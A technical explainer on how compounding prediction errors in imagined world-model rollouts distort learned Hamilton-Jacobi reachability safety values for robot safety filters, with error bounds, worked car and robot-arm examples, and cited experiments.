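# Compounding prediction error in imagined latent rollouts used to learn reachability safety values

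## What is learned in imagination, and where long predictions enter

A latent safety filter is control software that checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a safer one if the action would make failure unavoidable. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines, for every state of a system, whether some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. The classical methods need equations of motion and a small state. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables. A robot that works from camera images has far more variables and often no usable equations. Latent safety filters therefore rely on a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded data to compress observations into a vector and predict how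 that vector changes under an action. The safety computation runs on these predictions, which researchers call imagination.

Each prediction is slightly wrong, and its error carries over into the next prediction when that one starts from it. How much this matters for safety depends on where the method uses long chains of predictions and where it uses short ones.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed latent safety filters and first tested them on a simulated car. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s inside a square 2 m wide. Every 0.05 seconds it goes straight or turns left or right at 1.25 radians per second, and it must stay out of a disc of radius 0.5 m at the centre. The filter receives only a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and the car's heading, with no coordinates or equations.

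### The world model and its two kinds of latent state

For training data, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 drives with random steering, each lasting 100 steps or until the car left the square. They used these drives to train a world model with two parts. An encoder turns an observation into a latent state z, here a vector of 544 numbers. A transition model takes z and an action and outputs a latent state for the next time step.

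The model can compute the next latent state in two ways. The transition model forecasts the predicted latent, ẑ, without using the next image, while the encoder computes the inferred latent, z, after that image arrives. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes these as two modes of the same network, one for training on real data and one for imagining. If the model slightly underestimated the car's speed, ẑ would resemble the latent state of a car slightly farther from the obstacle, and the next image would reveal the difference. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the model's error by the Euclidean distance ‖z − ẑ‖. When the prediction starts from a correct latent state, this distance is the one-step error, ε.

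An imagined rollout feeds each predicted latent back into the transition model to get the next, with no new observations. The imagination horizon, H, is the number of steps before the rollout stops and restarts from real data. Drift is the distance after k steps between the imagined rollout and the trajectory the real system would have followed under the same actions.

World models differ in what their latent state contains. The car experiment used a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state combines a memory of 512 numbers with 32 sampled numbers that the encoder sets from the image. The same group used DINO-WM for a later experiment in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. DINO-WM's latent state comes straight from a pretrained image encoder, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the last three frames. The encoder limits the filter in both designs because,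 as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a filter can distinguish only situations that the encoder distinguishes, however good the predictions are.

### From failure margin to safety value

The failure margin ℓ(z) is a classifier, trained on images labelled safe or failed, that is negative when the latent state is a failure and positive otherwise. Its loss pushes ℓ above a small positive number δ on safe images and below −δ on failed ones, and is zero for any image already past its threshold. For the car, the simulator supplied the labels. For the bag of sweets, the lead author went through 1,300 recorded trajectories by hand and marked the frame where each spill began, which took about two and a half hours. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* distinguishes three ways to use such labels: training a classifier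 on top of a frozen world model, adding a label term to the world model's own training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone.

The margin describes only the present moment. A car 5 cm from the obstacle and heading straight for it has not failed yet, but no steering can prevent the collision. The safety value V(z) also covers the future. It is the worst margin the system will meet from z onwards if it takes the best available actions.

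V(z) = max over policies of [ min over all future steps t of ℓ(z_t) ]

A negative V means that failure is unavoidable, even if the current margin is positive. When the car is 0.75 m from the centre of the obstacle and pointing at it, the exact margin (the squared distance to the centre minus 0.5²) is about +0.31. But even on its tightest turn, a circle of radius 0.8 m, the car passes within 0.30 m of the centre, where the margin is −0.16. No other steering does better, so V is −0.16. To avoid a collision, the car had to start turning about 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre. Similarly, in one sequence from the robot-arm simulation of Nakamura and colleagues, the value was already negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, while the margin turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen over.

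Finding V from its definition would require a search over all sequences of actions. The safety backup replaces the search with a relation between neighbouring states, where z′ is the latent state that follows z under action a:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

A state's value is the lower of its own margin and the value of its best successor. In the example, the −0.16 comes from the point of closest approach, about twelve steps ahead, and twelve backups propagate it to the car's present position. When the transition model samples its predictions, as the recurrent one does, the backup averages V over the possible next latents.

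This equation has a defect as a recipe for learning. A function that assigns every state the same number, lower than any margin, also satisfies it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, are the source of the remedy that latent filters use, a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1−γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

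If the margin is bounded, these repeated backups converge to a single function, which is close to the undiscounted value when γ is close to 1. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1−γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

Some tasks also require the robot to get somewhere. Suppose the car must reach a parking space on the far side of the obstacle, and let m(z) be a target margin that is positive inside the space. The reach-avoid value is positive when the car can reach the target without failing on the way. Hsu and colleagues derived its backup, which in their paper has the opposite signs:

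V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ m(z), max over a of V(z′) } }

The discounted form multiplies this expression by γ and adds (1−γ) min{ ℓ(z), m(z) }. Solving the reaching and safety problems separately and combining the answers does not work. From some states, the car can reach the target or stay safe forever, but not both. Other states count as successes even though failure is certain in the end, because the car can reach the target first.

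Most published latent filters solve the avoid-only problem, which has no target margin. The filters of Nakamura and colleagues and of Cao and Bansal do this, as do *AnySafe* (2025), which lets the user specify the failure with an image at run time, and *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025). The avoid-only problem suits these filters because they have to work with any task policy, which already supplies the goal.

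### Training inside the world model

Once the world model is finished, its weights stay fixed and it takes the place of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner has a critic, a network Q(z, a) that estimates the safety value of taking action a in z and acting as safely as possible afterwards, so that V(z) is the largest Q(z, a) over all actions. It usually also has an actor, a network that proposes the safest action. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, spell out the updates, and the car experiment supplies the rule for restarting:

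1. Pick a recorded observation at random and encode it. A rollout that started from an arbitrary vector might begin in a latent state that matches no observation the model has ever received.
2. Let the current safety policy choose an action, predict the next latent state, and compute the margin. Repeat this H times without looking at any new observation (H was 25 for the car).
3. Store every step as a transition: the latent state, the action, the margin and the next latent state.
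4. Draw a random batch of stored transitions and move the critic's Q(z, a) towards the target (1−γ)ℓ + γ min{ ℓ, Q(z′, a′) }, where a′ is the action that the safety policy would take in z′.
5. Adjust the actor towards actions that the critic rates higher. The car has only three actions, so its software compares all three and needs no actor.
6. After H steps, drop the rollout and begin again from another recorded observation.

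The fourth step bootstraps by using Q(z′, a′), the learned value of the next state, in place of a longer rollout. A critic trained on 25-step rollouts can therefore account for a failure 40 steps away if other rollouts have covered the rest of the route.

Long predictions enter training through this loop. The latent state at step 25 comes from 25 successive predictions. By then the imagined car has driven for 1.25 seconds and covered 1.25 m, more than the width of the obstacle, with no image to correct its position. That latent state still goes into the store and is treated the same as one from step 1. The critic learns a value for it, and that value is used in the target for the state before it. The margin network also scores it, although that network was trained on latents inferred from real images. Nakamura and colleagues restarted the rollouts after 25 steps to keep them from drifting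 too far from the data.

A critic can also learn without imagination. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one with the same discounted target on transitions collected in the environment. The environment produces each next state, so there is no chain of predictions. However, the dangerous situations then have to occur on the robot or in a conventional simulator, which learning in imagination is meant to avoid.

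### One step at a time on the robot

At run time, the filter uses the same networks to predict only one step ahead. The encoder infers the latent state z from an image, and the task policy, which may be a trained network or a person with a controller, proposes an action. The transition model predicts the next latent state, and the filter evaluates V at that state. If the value is above a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action; otherwise, it carries out the safety policy's action. The encoder then infers a new latent state from the next image. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for the simulated arm and 0.3 for the real one, which made 15 such decisions a second.

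Cao and Bansal write this loop as an algorithm that begins each pass by comparing the last prediction with the encoder's latest inference. Prediction error can therefore affect only one step before the next observation arrives. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) draws the same contrast for an early world model by Ha and Schmidhuber, in which real interaction keeps the latent state tied to the environment and latent imagination does not.

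How much a new image corrects the latent state depends on the architecture. DINO-WM computes the new latent state from the current image alone, so it keeps nothing from the old prediction. In the recurrent model, the image resets only the 32 sampled numbers. The 512-number memory carries over and receives the new information one step later, when the sampled numbers feed into its next update. An error in the memory can therefore persist after a single observation, though new observations arrive at every step.

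Correcting the state does not correct its value, however. The filter can look only one step ahead because V already accounts for everything that might happen afterwards, and V does not change after training. Suppose training gave a value of +0.5 to the latent state of the car 0.75 m from the centre and heading straight for it. Even if the encoder recognised that situation perfectly from the image, the filter would let the car drive on. This error is a false safe, a doomed state valued as safe. The opposite error is a false unsafe, a safe state valued as doomed, which makes the filter intervene unnecessarily.

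In experiments with simulated cars, faulty world models have produced both errors. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the model on drives that contained no right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe whenever the escape was to the right. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the more dangerous error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, where they added a rectangular forbidden region that the car never entered in the training data. When an imagined rollout steered the car into this region, the model predicted a sudden jump to a safe place elsewhere, and a critic that learns from such rollouts overestimates the safety of driving there. Both faults come from gaps in the data, and one bad prediction is enough to cause either, so neither experiment isolates the effect of small errors accumulating over a rollout.

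## How one-step errors grow along a rollout

Drift can build up from predictions that are all nearly right, as well as from badly wrong ones like those behind the two faulty car filters. In *SkyJEPA*, a world model for quadrotor drones, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write each prediction after the first as the model applied to the true state plus the error so far. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) attributes the growth of errors to feeding predictions back into the model, not to the one-step error itself. How fast drift grows therefore depends on the new error that each step adds and the factor by which the model enlarges the error already present.

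### The recursion

Let e(t) be the drift after t steps, the distance between the imagined latent ẑ(t) and the latent z(t) that the encoder would infer on the real trajectory. The bound on e(t+1) uses a third latent, the one the model would predict from the correct z(t).

- This third state differs from the real next latent z(t+1) by a one-step error from a correct start, which is at most ε.
- It differs from the imagined next latent ẑ(t+1) because the model received z(t) in one case and ẑ(t) in the other. If the model stretches the distance between two latent states by a factor of at most L, this difference is at most L·e(t).

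Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant of the model. The direct distance from ẑ(t+1) to z(t+1) cannot exceed the detour through the third state, so

e(t+1) ≤ ε + L·e(t)

The rollout starts from an encoded observation, which makes e(0) zero. The drift is then at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After t steps the sum is

e(t) ≤ ε (L^t − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply tε when L is exactly 1. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound takes these values:

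| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step, but at 25 steps, the imagination horizon of the car experiment, their bounds differ by a factor of ten. Halving ε to 0.005 halves every number in the table, but it allows fewer extra steps when L is above 1. With L = 1, the bound reaches 0.25 after 50 steps instead of 25. With L = 1.1, it reaches 0.98 after about 32 steps instead of 25.

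The timing of an error matters too. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a version of the bound in which each step has its own error, multiplied by L once for every step that follows. With L = 1.1, an error made in the first step is almost ten times as large by step 25. With L = 0.9, only 8% of it remains. An error in the starting state is multiplied the same way, and *SJEPA* (2026) includes it as an extra term, L^t·e(0).

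*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the standard published form of this bound. Its theorem has the same sum, but L is the smaller of two constants, one for the learned model and one for the real system. The second constant comes from comparing both next states with the state that the real system would reach from the imagined ẑ(t). In this derivation, the real dynamics amplify the existing error, and the one-step error has to be small at the imagined state instead of the real one. Either derivation works under the paper's assumption that the one-step error stays below ε in every state and under every action.

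The drift equals the bound at every step if the real system multiplies the state by L and the model does the same but always adds ε. This is a systematic error, such as always underestimating a speed. Errors that point in random directions partly cancel. With L = 1 and independent errors of 0.01, the typical drift after 25 steps is about 0.05, a fifth of the bound.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) assumes that the environment induces a true transition map in latent space. Such a map may not exist, because the encoder may discard information, and two situations with the same latent state may then develop differently. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) avoids this assumption by taking ε along the realised trajectory and L from the learned model, as in the derivation above. It also extends the bound to models that predict from several past frames, such as DINO-WM,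 by treating the stack of recent latents as the state.

A model that predicts the state 25 steps ahead in a single pass doesn't take its own predictions as input, so it doesn't amplify earlier errors. But *Beyond Myopic World Models* points out that the mapping from current to future state may become harder to learn as the interval grows. The safety value also depends on the worst margin along the trajectory, so predicting only the end state would not be enough to compute it.

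### Contracting, neutral and unstable motion

L depends strongly on the physical system. Suppose a robot arm holds a swinging bag. Two copies of the bag with slightly different swings both end up hanging still, so an early error fades. These dynamics are contracting, with L below 1, and the error bound levels off at ε/(1 − L). For ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, that limit is 0.1, however long the rollout.

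For a car that coasts at constant speed, L is near 1, so errors stay about the same size and new ones add to them. Two copies that start 1 cm apart with the same heading and steering remain 1 cm apart. Errors in heading are somewhat worse because they also push the car sideways. If the model turned the simulated car 0.01 radians too far at every step of a straight drive, the heading would be off by 0.25 radians after 25 steps and the position by about 15 cm, nearly a third of the obstacle's radius.

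A block balanced on an edge is unstable, so a tiny lean to either side determines where it lands. For a thin block 10 cm tall, elementary mechanics implies that the lean doubles about every 0.06 seconds, or grows by a factor of about 1.8 in each 0.05-second step. A difference of 0.01 would grow to 1 in fewer than eight steps if the floor didn't stop it. Two copies that fall to opposite sides stay apart even after they land. These balance points matter for safety because they separate blocks that will stand from blocks that will fall.

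In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) used a simulated linear system with three state variables to test this dependence. They varied the system's eigenvalues, which determine whether deviations die out or grow in the long run, and trained neural networks to predict one step ahead. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the prediction error soon reached a steady level. The error rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. They also varied the data, noise, number of dimensions and model type, and concluded that the dynamics most strongly influenced the size and shape of the error.

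The learned model has its own L, which can differ from that of the physics. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, estimated how much latent models expand distances. They took pairs of latent states, ran the model on both for 20 steps with matching actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. For models trained without a multi-step loss, this ratio was below about 2.5 for 95% of pairs in a simulated pendulum, 3 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 5 for videos of moving digits. These ratios correspond to average growth of roughly 5 to 8% per step, so the table's L = 1.1 is somewhat high by comparison. Growth can exceed these rates, since one pair in twenty stretched more and a single step can stretch more than the average.

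The average 20-step factor also depended on the size of the latent state. On the same digit videos, it was 0.91 with 16 latent numbers, 3.47 with 32, and 4.96 with either 64 or 128. The videos did not change, so the extra expansion came from the learned models.

Making L as small as possible would be a mistake. A model that predicts the same latent state whatever its input has L = 0 and never compounds an error, but its one-step error is large. Similarly, a contracting model of a toppling block would predict that the block rights itself. Asadi and colleagues found this trade-off when they limited the weights of networks that modelled a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They trained a policy on long trajectories inside each model and tested it in the original environment. An intermediate limit gave the best results in both tasks.

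### Where the bound falls short

Engineers usually estimate ε on recorded data, where the model is most accurate. In safety training, however, the current safety policy chooses the actions, and it may steer in ways that no recorded drive contains. The real trajectory in the definition of drift is then unrecorded, and the one-step error along it may be larger than the estimate. Drift makes this worse by moving the imagined state even further from the data.

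*Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026), which studies models for time-series forecasting, includes this effect in the recursion. Its bound uses the real system's L and lets the model's one-step error increase with distance from the real path. The effective L is the real system's L plus the rate of this increase. Suppose the real system is neutral, with L = 1, and the one-step error rises by 0.1 for every unit of drift. The effective L is 1.1, and the bound after 25 steps is 0.98 instead of 0.25. The imagined path of a coasting car can therefore drift like that of an unstable system if the model's accuracy falls quickly away from the data.

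Contact between objects can make L very large at the point of contact, because two almost identical states can have very different successors. If a gripper passes 1 mm above a block, the block stays where it is, but if the gripper is 2 mm lower, it may knock the block over. In an otherwise neutral rollout with ε = 0.01, the bound after ten steps is 0.10. If contact in the eleventh step multiplies distances by 50, the bound jumps to 5.01, whereas each of the other 24 steps adds only 0.01.

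Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, use a related bound for models that predict physical states. It holds only where the motion is smooth and the predictions stay nearly accurate, and they call it vacuous at contacts and shocks. One of their models predicts a ball bouncing inside a cube. When they tested it with gravity and bounciness far outside the training range, they traced the position error at one prediction length to miscounted wall collisions rather than small errors in each step. Some contacts cause only brief errors. If the ball hits a wall one step too early in the imagined rollout, its velocity is completely wrong for that step but nearly right again once the real ball has bounced. A worst-case L does not distinguish these contacts from those with lasting effects.

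When transitions are random, imagined and real trajectories separate even if the model is perfect. Suppose the environment moves a state up or down by c with equal probability, and the model has learned exactly that. At each step, the sampled move differs from the observed one by 2c half the time. After 25 steps, the typical distance between the trajectories is about 7c. The recurrent world model in the car experiment samples part of every latent it predicts, so some of its drift may come from this randomness.

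Asadi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing probability distributions instead of single outcomes. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, this distance is zero for the perfect model and |c₁ − c₂| for a model whose jumps have size c₂ when the real ones have size c₁. Their theorem therefore bounds only the model's error, whereas the distance ‖z − ẑ‖ between one prediction and one observation also includes random variation.

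Hidden properties of the environment have a similar effect. In Lambert and colleagues' linear system, each trajectory had its own randomly chosen response to actions, which no single model could learn. When they set all actions to zero, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 100. A camera image may also not show how heavy a block is, and better training on the same images would not remove the resulting error.

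Distances in a latent space have no fixed physical meaning. Multiplying every latent vector by ten would make ε and the drift ten times as large without changing any prediction. Even within a single latent space, a drift of 0.1 might mean that a shadow has moved or that the car is 5 cm closer to the obstacle.

*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) makes drift comparable between models by dividing it by the average distance between the latents of unrelated states. On this scale, a drift of 1 means that the imagined state resembles the real one no more than a randomly chosen state does. If the numbers in the table were on this scale, the bound for L = 1.1 would reach 1 at about 25 steps, and its value of 11.6 at 50 steps would add almost no information.

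### Drift that lands on a familiar state

The recursion suggests that an imagined rollout moves gradually away from the real trajectory, perhaps towards latent states that no observation would produce. A rollout can also leave the real trajectory and land on a state that is well covered by the model's training data. The clearest example is the imagined car that jumped out of the forbidden rectangle in the experiment by Seo and colleagues. A real car moves 5 cm per step and could not make this jump, but the image after the jump, viewed on its own, shows an ordinary scene.

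This probably happens because the model has learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, which included none from inside the rectangle. Seo and colleagues observe that generative world models often produce familiar outputs from unfamiliar inputs. A detector that examines only the predicted latent can therefore miss the error.

They tested such detectors in another version of the car task. The forbidden areas were two strips along opposite sides of the square, and none of the 1,000 training drives entered them. During safety training, each detector marked unfamiliar predictions as failures. When the detector used only the latent state, the resulting safety value correctly classified 56% of the unsafe states. When it used both the latent state and the action, the figure rose to 87%. The action helps because driving into a strip is unfamiliar, even if the predicted result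 looks normal.

In the recursion, such a jump is one step with a very large error. An estimate of ε from recorded drives does not include this error because those drives contain no jumps. After the jump, the rollout continues from a state where the model is accurate, so each later step looks correct on its own. But the drift remains large because the imagined car is no longer where the real car would be.

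Small errors could have the same result even without a gap in the data. Suppose an imagined block is about to topple, but accumulated errors move it back across its balance point. The model then correctly predicts that a block in this position stays upright. The real block falls over, even though every latent state in the rollout is plausible and every step is nearly right.

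## How drift changes the safety value

A drifted rollout still produces a safety value, because the margin network assigns a number to any latent state. The value is wrong only to the extent that drift changes the worst margin in the rollout. If the imagined car is 5 cm off course in an empty corner of the square, the worst margin may not change, but at the edge of the obstacle the same error can make a collision look like a near miss.

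### The error over a finite rollout

Suppose the system follows one fixed sequence of actions for H steps, once in reality and once in imagination. Let K be the most that the margin ℓ can change per unit of distance between latent states. If the drift at step t is e(t), the imagined and real margins at that step differ by at most K·e(t).

The two worst margins cannot differ by more than the largest of these gaps. At the step where the real margin is lowest, the imagined margin is at most K·e(t) higher, and the imagined minimum is no higher than that. The same argument with the roles exchanged limits the error in the other direction. Choosing the best action sequence does not enlarge the error either, since the best imagined outcome can exceed the best real one only by as much as some single sequence is overrated. For a system without randomness, therefore,

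|V̂ − V| ≤ K · max e(t)

where V̂ is the value computed in imagination and the maximum covers every step up to H and every action sequence.

A sum of rewards, the usual objective in reinforcement learning, adds the errors of all steps. With a one-step error of 0.01, a steepness of 1 and neutral dynamics (L = 1), drift reaches at most 0.25 after 25 steps. The worst margin can then be wrong by up to 0.25, and the sum of 25 rewards by up to 3.25. With L = 1.1, these errors can reach 0.98 and 8.3.

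But a minimum can depend entirely on one step, and the filter's decision depends on the minimum's sign. Suppose L is 1.1 and the real trajectory has its worst margin, −0.1, at step 12. The drift bound at that step is about 0.21, so the imagined margin could be as high as +0.11. If the other imagined steps are safe, the whole rollout then counts as safe. The drift bound exceeds 0.1 from step 8 onwards, so drift could hide a margin of −0.1 at any of those steps.

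For a fixed action sequence, taking the minimum margin over the rollout makes false alarms easier than misses. One imagined step below zero marks the whole rollout as a failure, whereas an unsafe rollout is missed only if every imagined step has a positive margin. A car that starts 0.75 m from the obstacle's centre and turns as tightly as it can spends about 14 steps inside the disc. Independent errors would almost never make all 14 look safe. But drift carries over from step to step, so it can shift the whole path. A shift of 20 cm outwards moves the closest approach from 0.30 m to 0.50 m and makes all 14 steps look safe at once.

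### Why errors lean towards false safe

The safety value also takes a maximum over actions, which favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are equally safe, and the predicted value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The backup uses the highest of the ten predictions, which is about 1.5σ too high on average. The average excess is about 2.5σ with 100 actions and 0.85σ with the car's three. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, and its actor searches that range for the action with the highest critic value. Similar actions share much of their error, so the effective number of options is smaller than the number of actions the actor could try.

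The excess is largest when the actions are close to equal. It averages 0.56σ for two equally good actions, but only about 0.01σ when one is truly better by 3σ. The bias is therefore small when there is a single clear escape route.

Classifying states by the sign of their value adds to the asymmetry. One sufficiently overrated action can make a doomed state count as safe, but a safe state counts as doomed only if every action that would keep it safe is underrated enough to look unsafe. Each further backup again picks the highest-valued action, so overestimation can build up from state to state, though the backup never assigns a value above the state's own margin, ℓ(z). If the margin network is correct, states that have already failed therefore keep their negative values. The states wrongly counted as safe are doomed states that have not failed yet, which are the ones the filter exists to detect.

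Some of these errors come from the critic and some from the world model. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic with double Q-learning, in which one copy of the network chooses the action and another evaluates it. This reduces the influence of a chance error in one copy on the target. But both copies learn from the same world model, so both overrate an action whose consequences the model predicts too favourably. Other common remedies lower the critic's estimates. Nakamura and colleagues point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that this does little harm in ordinary reinforcement learning, where only the resulting policy matters. A safety filter uses the critic's estimates directly, so an estimate that is too low causes needless interventions.

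Averaging over random outcomes can hide danger too. If an action leads to a value of +0.3 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, the average is +0.22, and the state counts as safe despite a one-in-ten chance of unavoidable failure. This can happen even with a perfect world model. Nakamura and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the worst of several sampled outcomes, or with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight.

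Seo and colleagues found that the standard latent filter misclassified unsafe states as safe when its world model was trained on data with few failures. The data consisted of 1,000 drives that never entered a doomed state and 50 random drives that could enter one.

They found a similar problem in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 random starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter and 30% with the standard latent filter. When the filter also treated highly uncertain predictions as failures, the failure rate fell to 20%, but the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. The world model's average loss along the executed trajectories was about 60 with the standard filter, 59 with no filter and 43 with the uncertainty-aware filter, so the standard safety policy did not keep the arm where the model was accurate.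 This is consistent with the policy favouring actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, but the experiment did not separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the data gaps that caused the errors.

### When the lean reverses

The maximum cannot select an escape that the world model cannot predict. This is why the filter that Nakamura and colleagues trained on drives without right turns marked avoidable collisions as unavoidable.

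The exact margin shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the car is 0.75 m short of the obstacle's centre, measured along its heading, and 0.40 m to the right of it. A full right turn keeps the car at least 0.61 m from the centre, which gives a safety value of about +0.13. Without right turns, the best option is to drive straight on, which takes the car inside the disc, 0.40 m from the centre, and gives a value of −0.09. A safe position can therefore be classified as unsafe even when the obstacle and the car's current position are represented correctly.

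Gaps in the training data affect whether the safety value is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Dangerous actions may appear harmless if the data contain too few failures, and avoidable failures may appear unavoidable if the data contain too few escapes. Systematic model errors can also shift the value in either direction. A model that exaggerates how sharply the car turns makes some unsafe states look safe, while one that underestimates it makes some safe states look unsafe.

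With good coverage, the errors do not necessarily lean towards false safe either. When the training data included all three actions, the car's latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues compared it with a critic trained by the same method on the car's exact state and equations. That critic had 1.1% false safes and 0.8% false unsafes, so replacing the exact system with the learned one moved the errors towards caution. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the world model, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the transition model from that of the failure classifier trained with it. A classifier that made the obstacle slightly too large would also move the errors towards caution. With only three actions and thorough data, such an error could easily outweigh the selection bias.

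### Short rollouts still chain errors

Stopping each rollout before much drift accumulates lowers the finite-rollout bound, but it is not a full remedy because the safety value covers more than the steps in the rollout. The critic bootstraps, so the value of the last state includes an estimate of everything that follows.

Prediction errors can compound through the critic's targets even if every rollout restarts from a recorded image after one step. The critic moves the value of the encoded state z towards a target that contains the value of the predicted state ẑ′. It learns that second value from other training examples near ẑ′, whose targets contain the values of their own predicted successors, so repeated updates chain the one-step predictions together. If training converges and the starting states cover the relevant region, the critic satisfies the discounted safety backup with ẑ′ as the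 next state. That equation does not depend on the rollout length H, and its solution is the value of a system that behaves like the world model over the effective horizon set by γ.

The simulated car turns at 1.25 radians per second. Suppose the world model predicts 1.5. Each imagined turning step then adds 0.0125 radians too much to the heading, which is less than one degree, and the predicted turning circle has a radius of 0.67 m instead of 0.80 m. A car heading straight for the obstacle has to start turning about 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre, but the model predicts that it can wait until 0.96 m.

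At 1.00 m, the true value is about −0.02 and the learned value is about +0.04, so the learned value marks an unsafe state as safe. A critic trained only on one-step rollouts would converge to this error even though the closest approach is about 14 steps away and no stored rollout would contain a heading error above 0.0125 radians.

Published filters combine short rollouts with discount factors that reach much further. Under the interpretation of γ as the probability that an episode continues, the average episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps:

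| Filter | Source | Rollout length | Discount factor | Average episode in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with one obstacle | Nakamura and colleagues | 25 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| Car with gaps in its data | Seo and colleagues | 20 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| Robot arm handling blocks | Seo and colleagues | 30 | 0.85, rising to 0.9999 | up to 10,000 |
| Latent control barrier function | Nakamura and colleagues | 8 | 0.995 | 200 |

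Despite these averages, some values depend on far fewer than 10,000 errors. In the steering example, the car's worst margin comes after about 14 steps, and later errors have little effect. When a robot has to hold an open bag level indefinitely, only the discount factor limits how many errors affect the value. The safety policy can also correct some errors in the imagined rollout. If a random error pushes the imagined car to the left, the policy can steer back at the next step. It cannot correct a turning rate that is wrong at every step, because it relies on that rate to steer.

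Shortening rollouts controls which states the critic trains on. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues stopped after eight steps because the world model's predictions degraded over longer rollouts. States close to a real observation are likely to give the transition model and the margin network inputs closer to their training data. Each prediction may then be more accurate, but shortening rollouts doesn't reduce the number of predictions the value depends on.

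The policy that generates the rollouts also affects which states they cover. In the same paper, half of the training rollouts began with actions from the robot's task policy instead of the safety policy. In a test with a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets, a filter trained without these rollouts permitted erratic movements, and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The critic had seldom been trained on the consequences of the actions it later evaluated.

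Learning from predicted states can fail even when each prediction goes only one step ahead. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in Dyna, a family of methods that supplement real experience with transitions from a learned model. The agent may rarely visit a simulated state, or be unable to reach it at all, so the state's value may be almost arbitrary. Updating a real state towards that value then misleads the policy. The first backup in every latent rollout is an update of this kind, because it moves the value of an encoded observation towards that of a predicted latent.

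Aminmansour and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna. Three update the values of real states towards those of simulated states. The fourth runs its model backwards from real states and updates the values of the simulated earlier states instead. In an environment designed to expose the problem, the first three failed when the model was imperfect and the fourth did not. The same pattern appeared in three standard benchmarks. The results support the mechanism, but they do not show how large the error would be in a safety value, because these agents maximised sums of rewards.

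The critic's training error may not reveal the problem. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives at normal speed, then tested the car in a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, the car with the single obstacle would have to start turning 1.20 m from the centre instead of 1.02 m. One of the filters they tested, ACoFi, becomes more cautious when the critic's value exceeds its bootstrapped target. After the car entered the zone, this excess stayed at zero for several steps, so the filter did not adapt and the car crashed. The value and its target came from the same faulty model, so they could match while both were wrong.

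### How steep the margin is

A one-step error of ε changes the value of the next state by at most ε times the steepness of V. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues proved how this steepness depends on that of the margin, K. If the dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most L per step and γL is below 1, then

steepness of V ≤ K · max{ 1, (1−γ) / (1−γL) }

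The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the current margins determine the values, the values differ by at most K times the distance between the states. If future margins determine them, the next states are at most L times as far apart, and the difference between the next states' values contributes with weight γ. For contracting or neutral dynamics (L ≤ 1), V is therefore no steeper than the margin.

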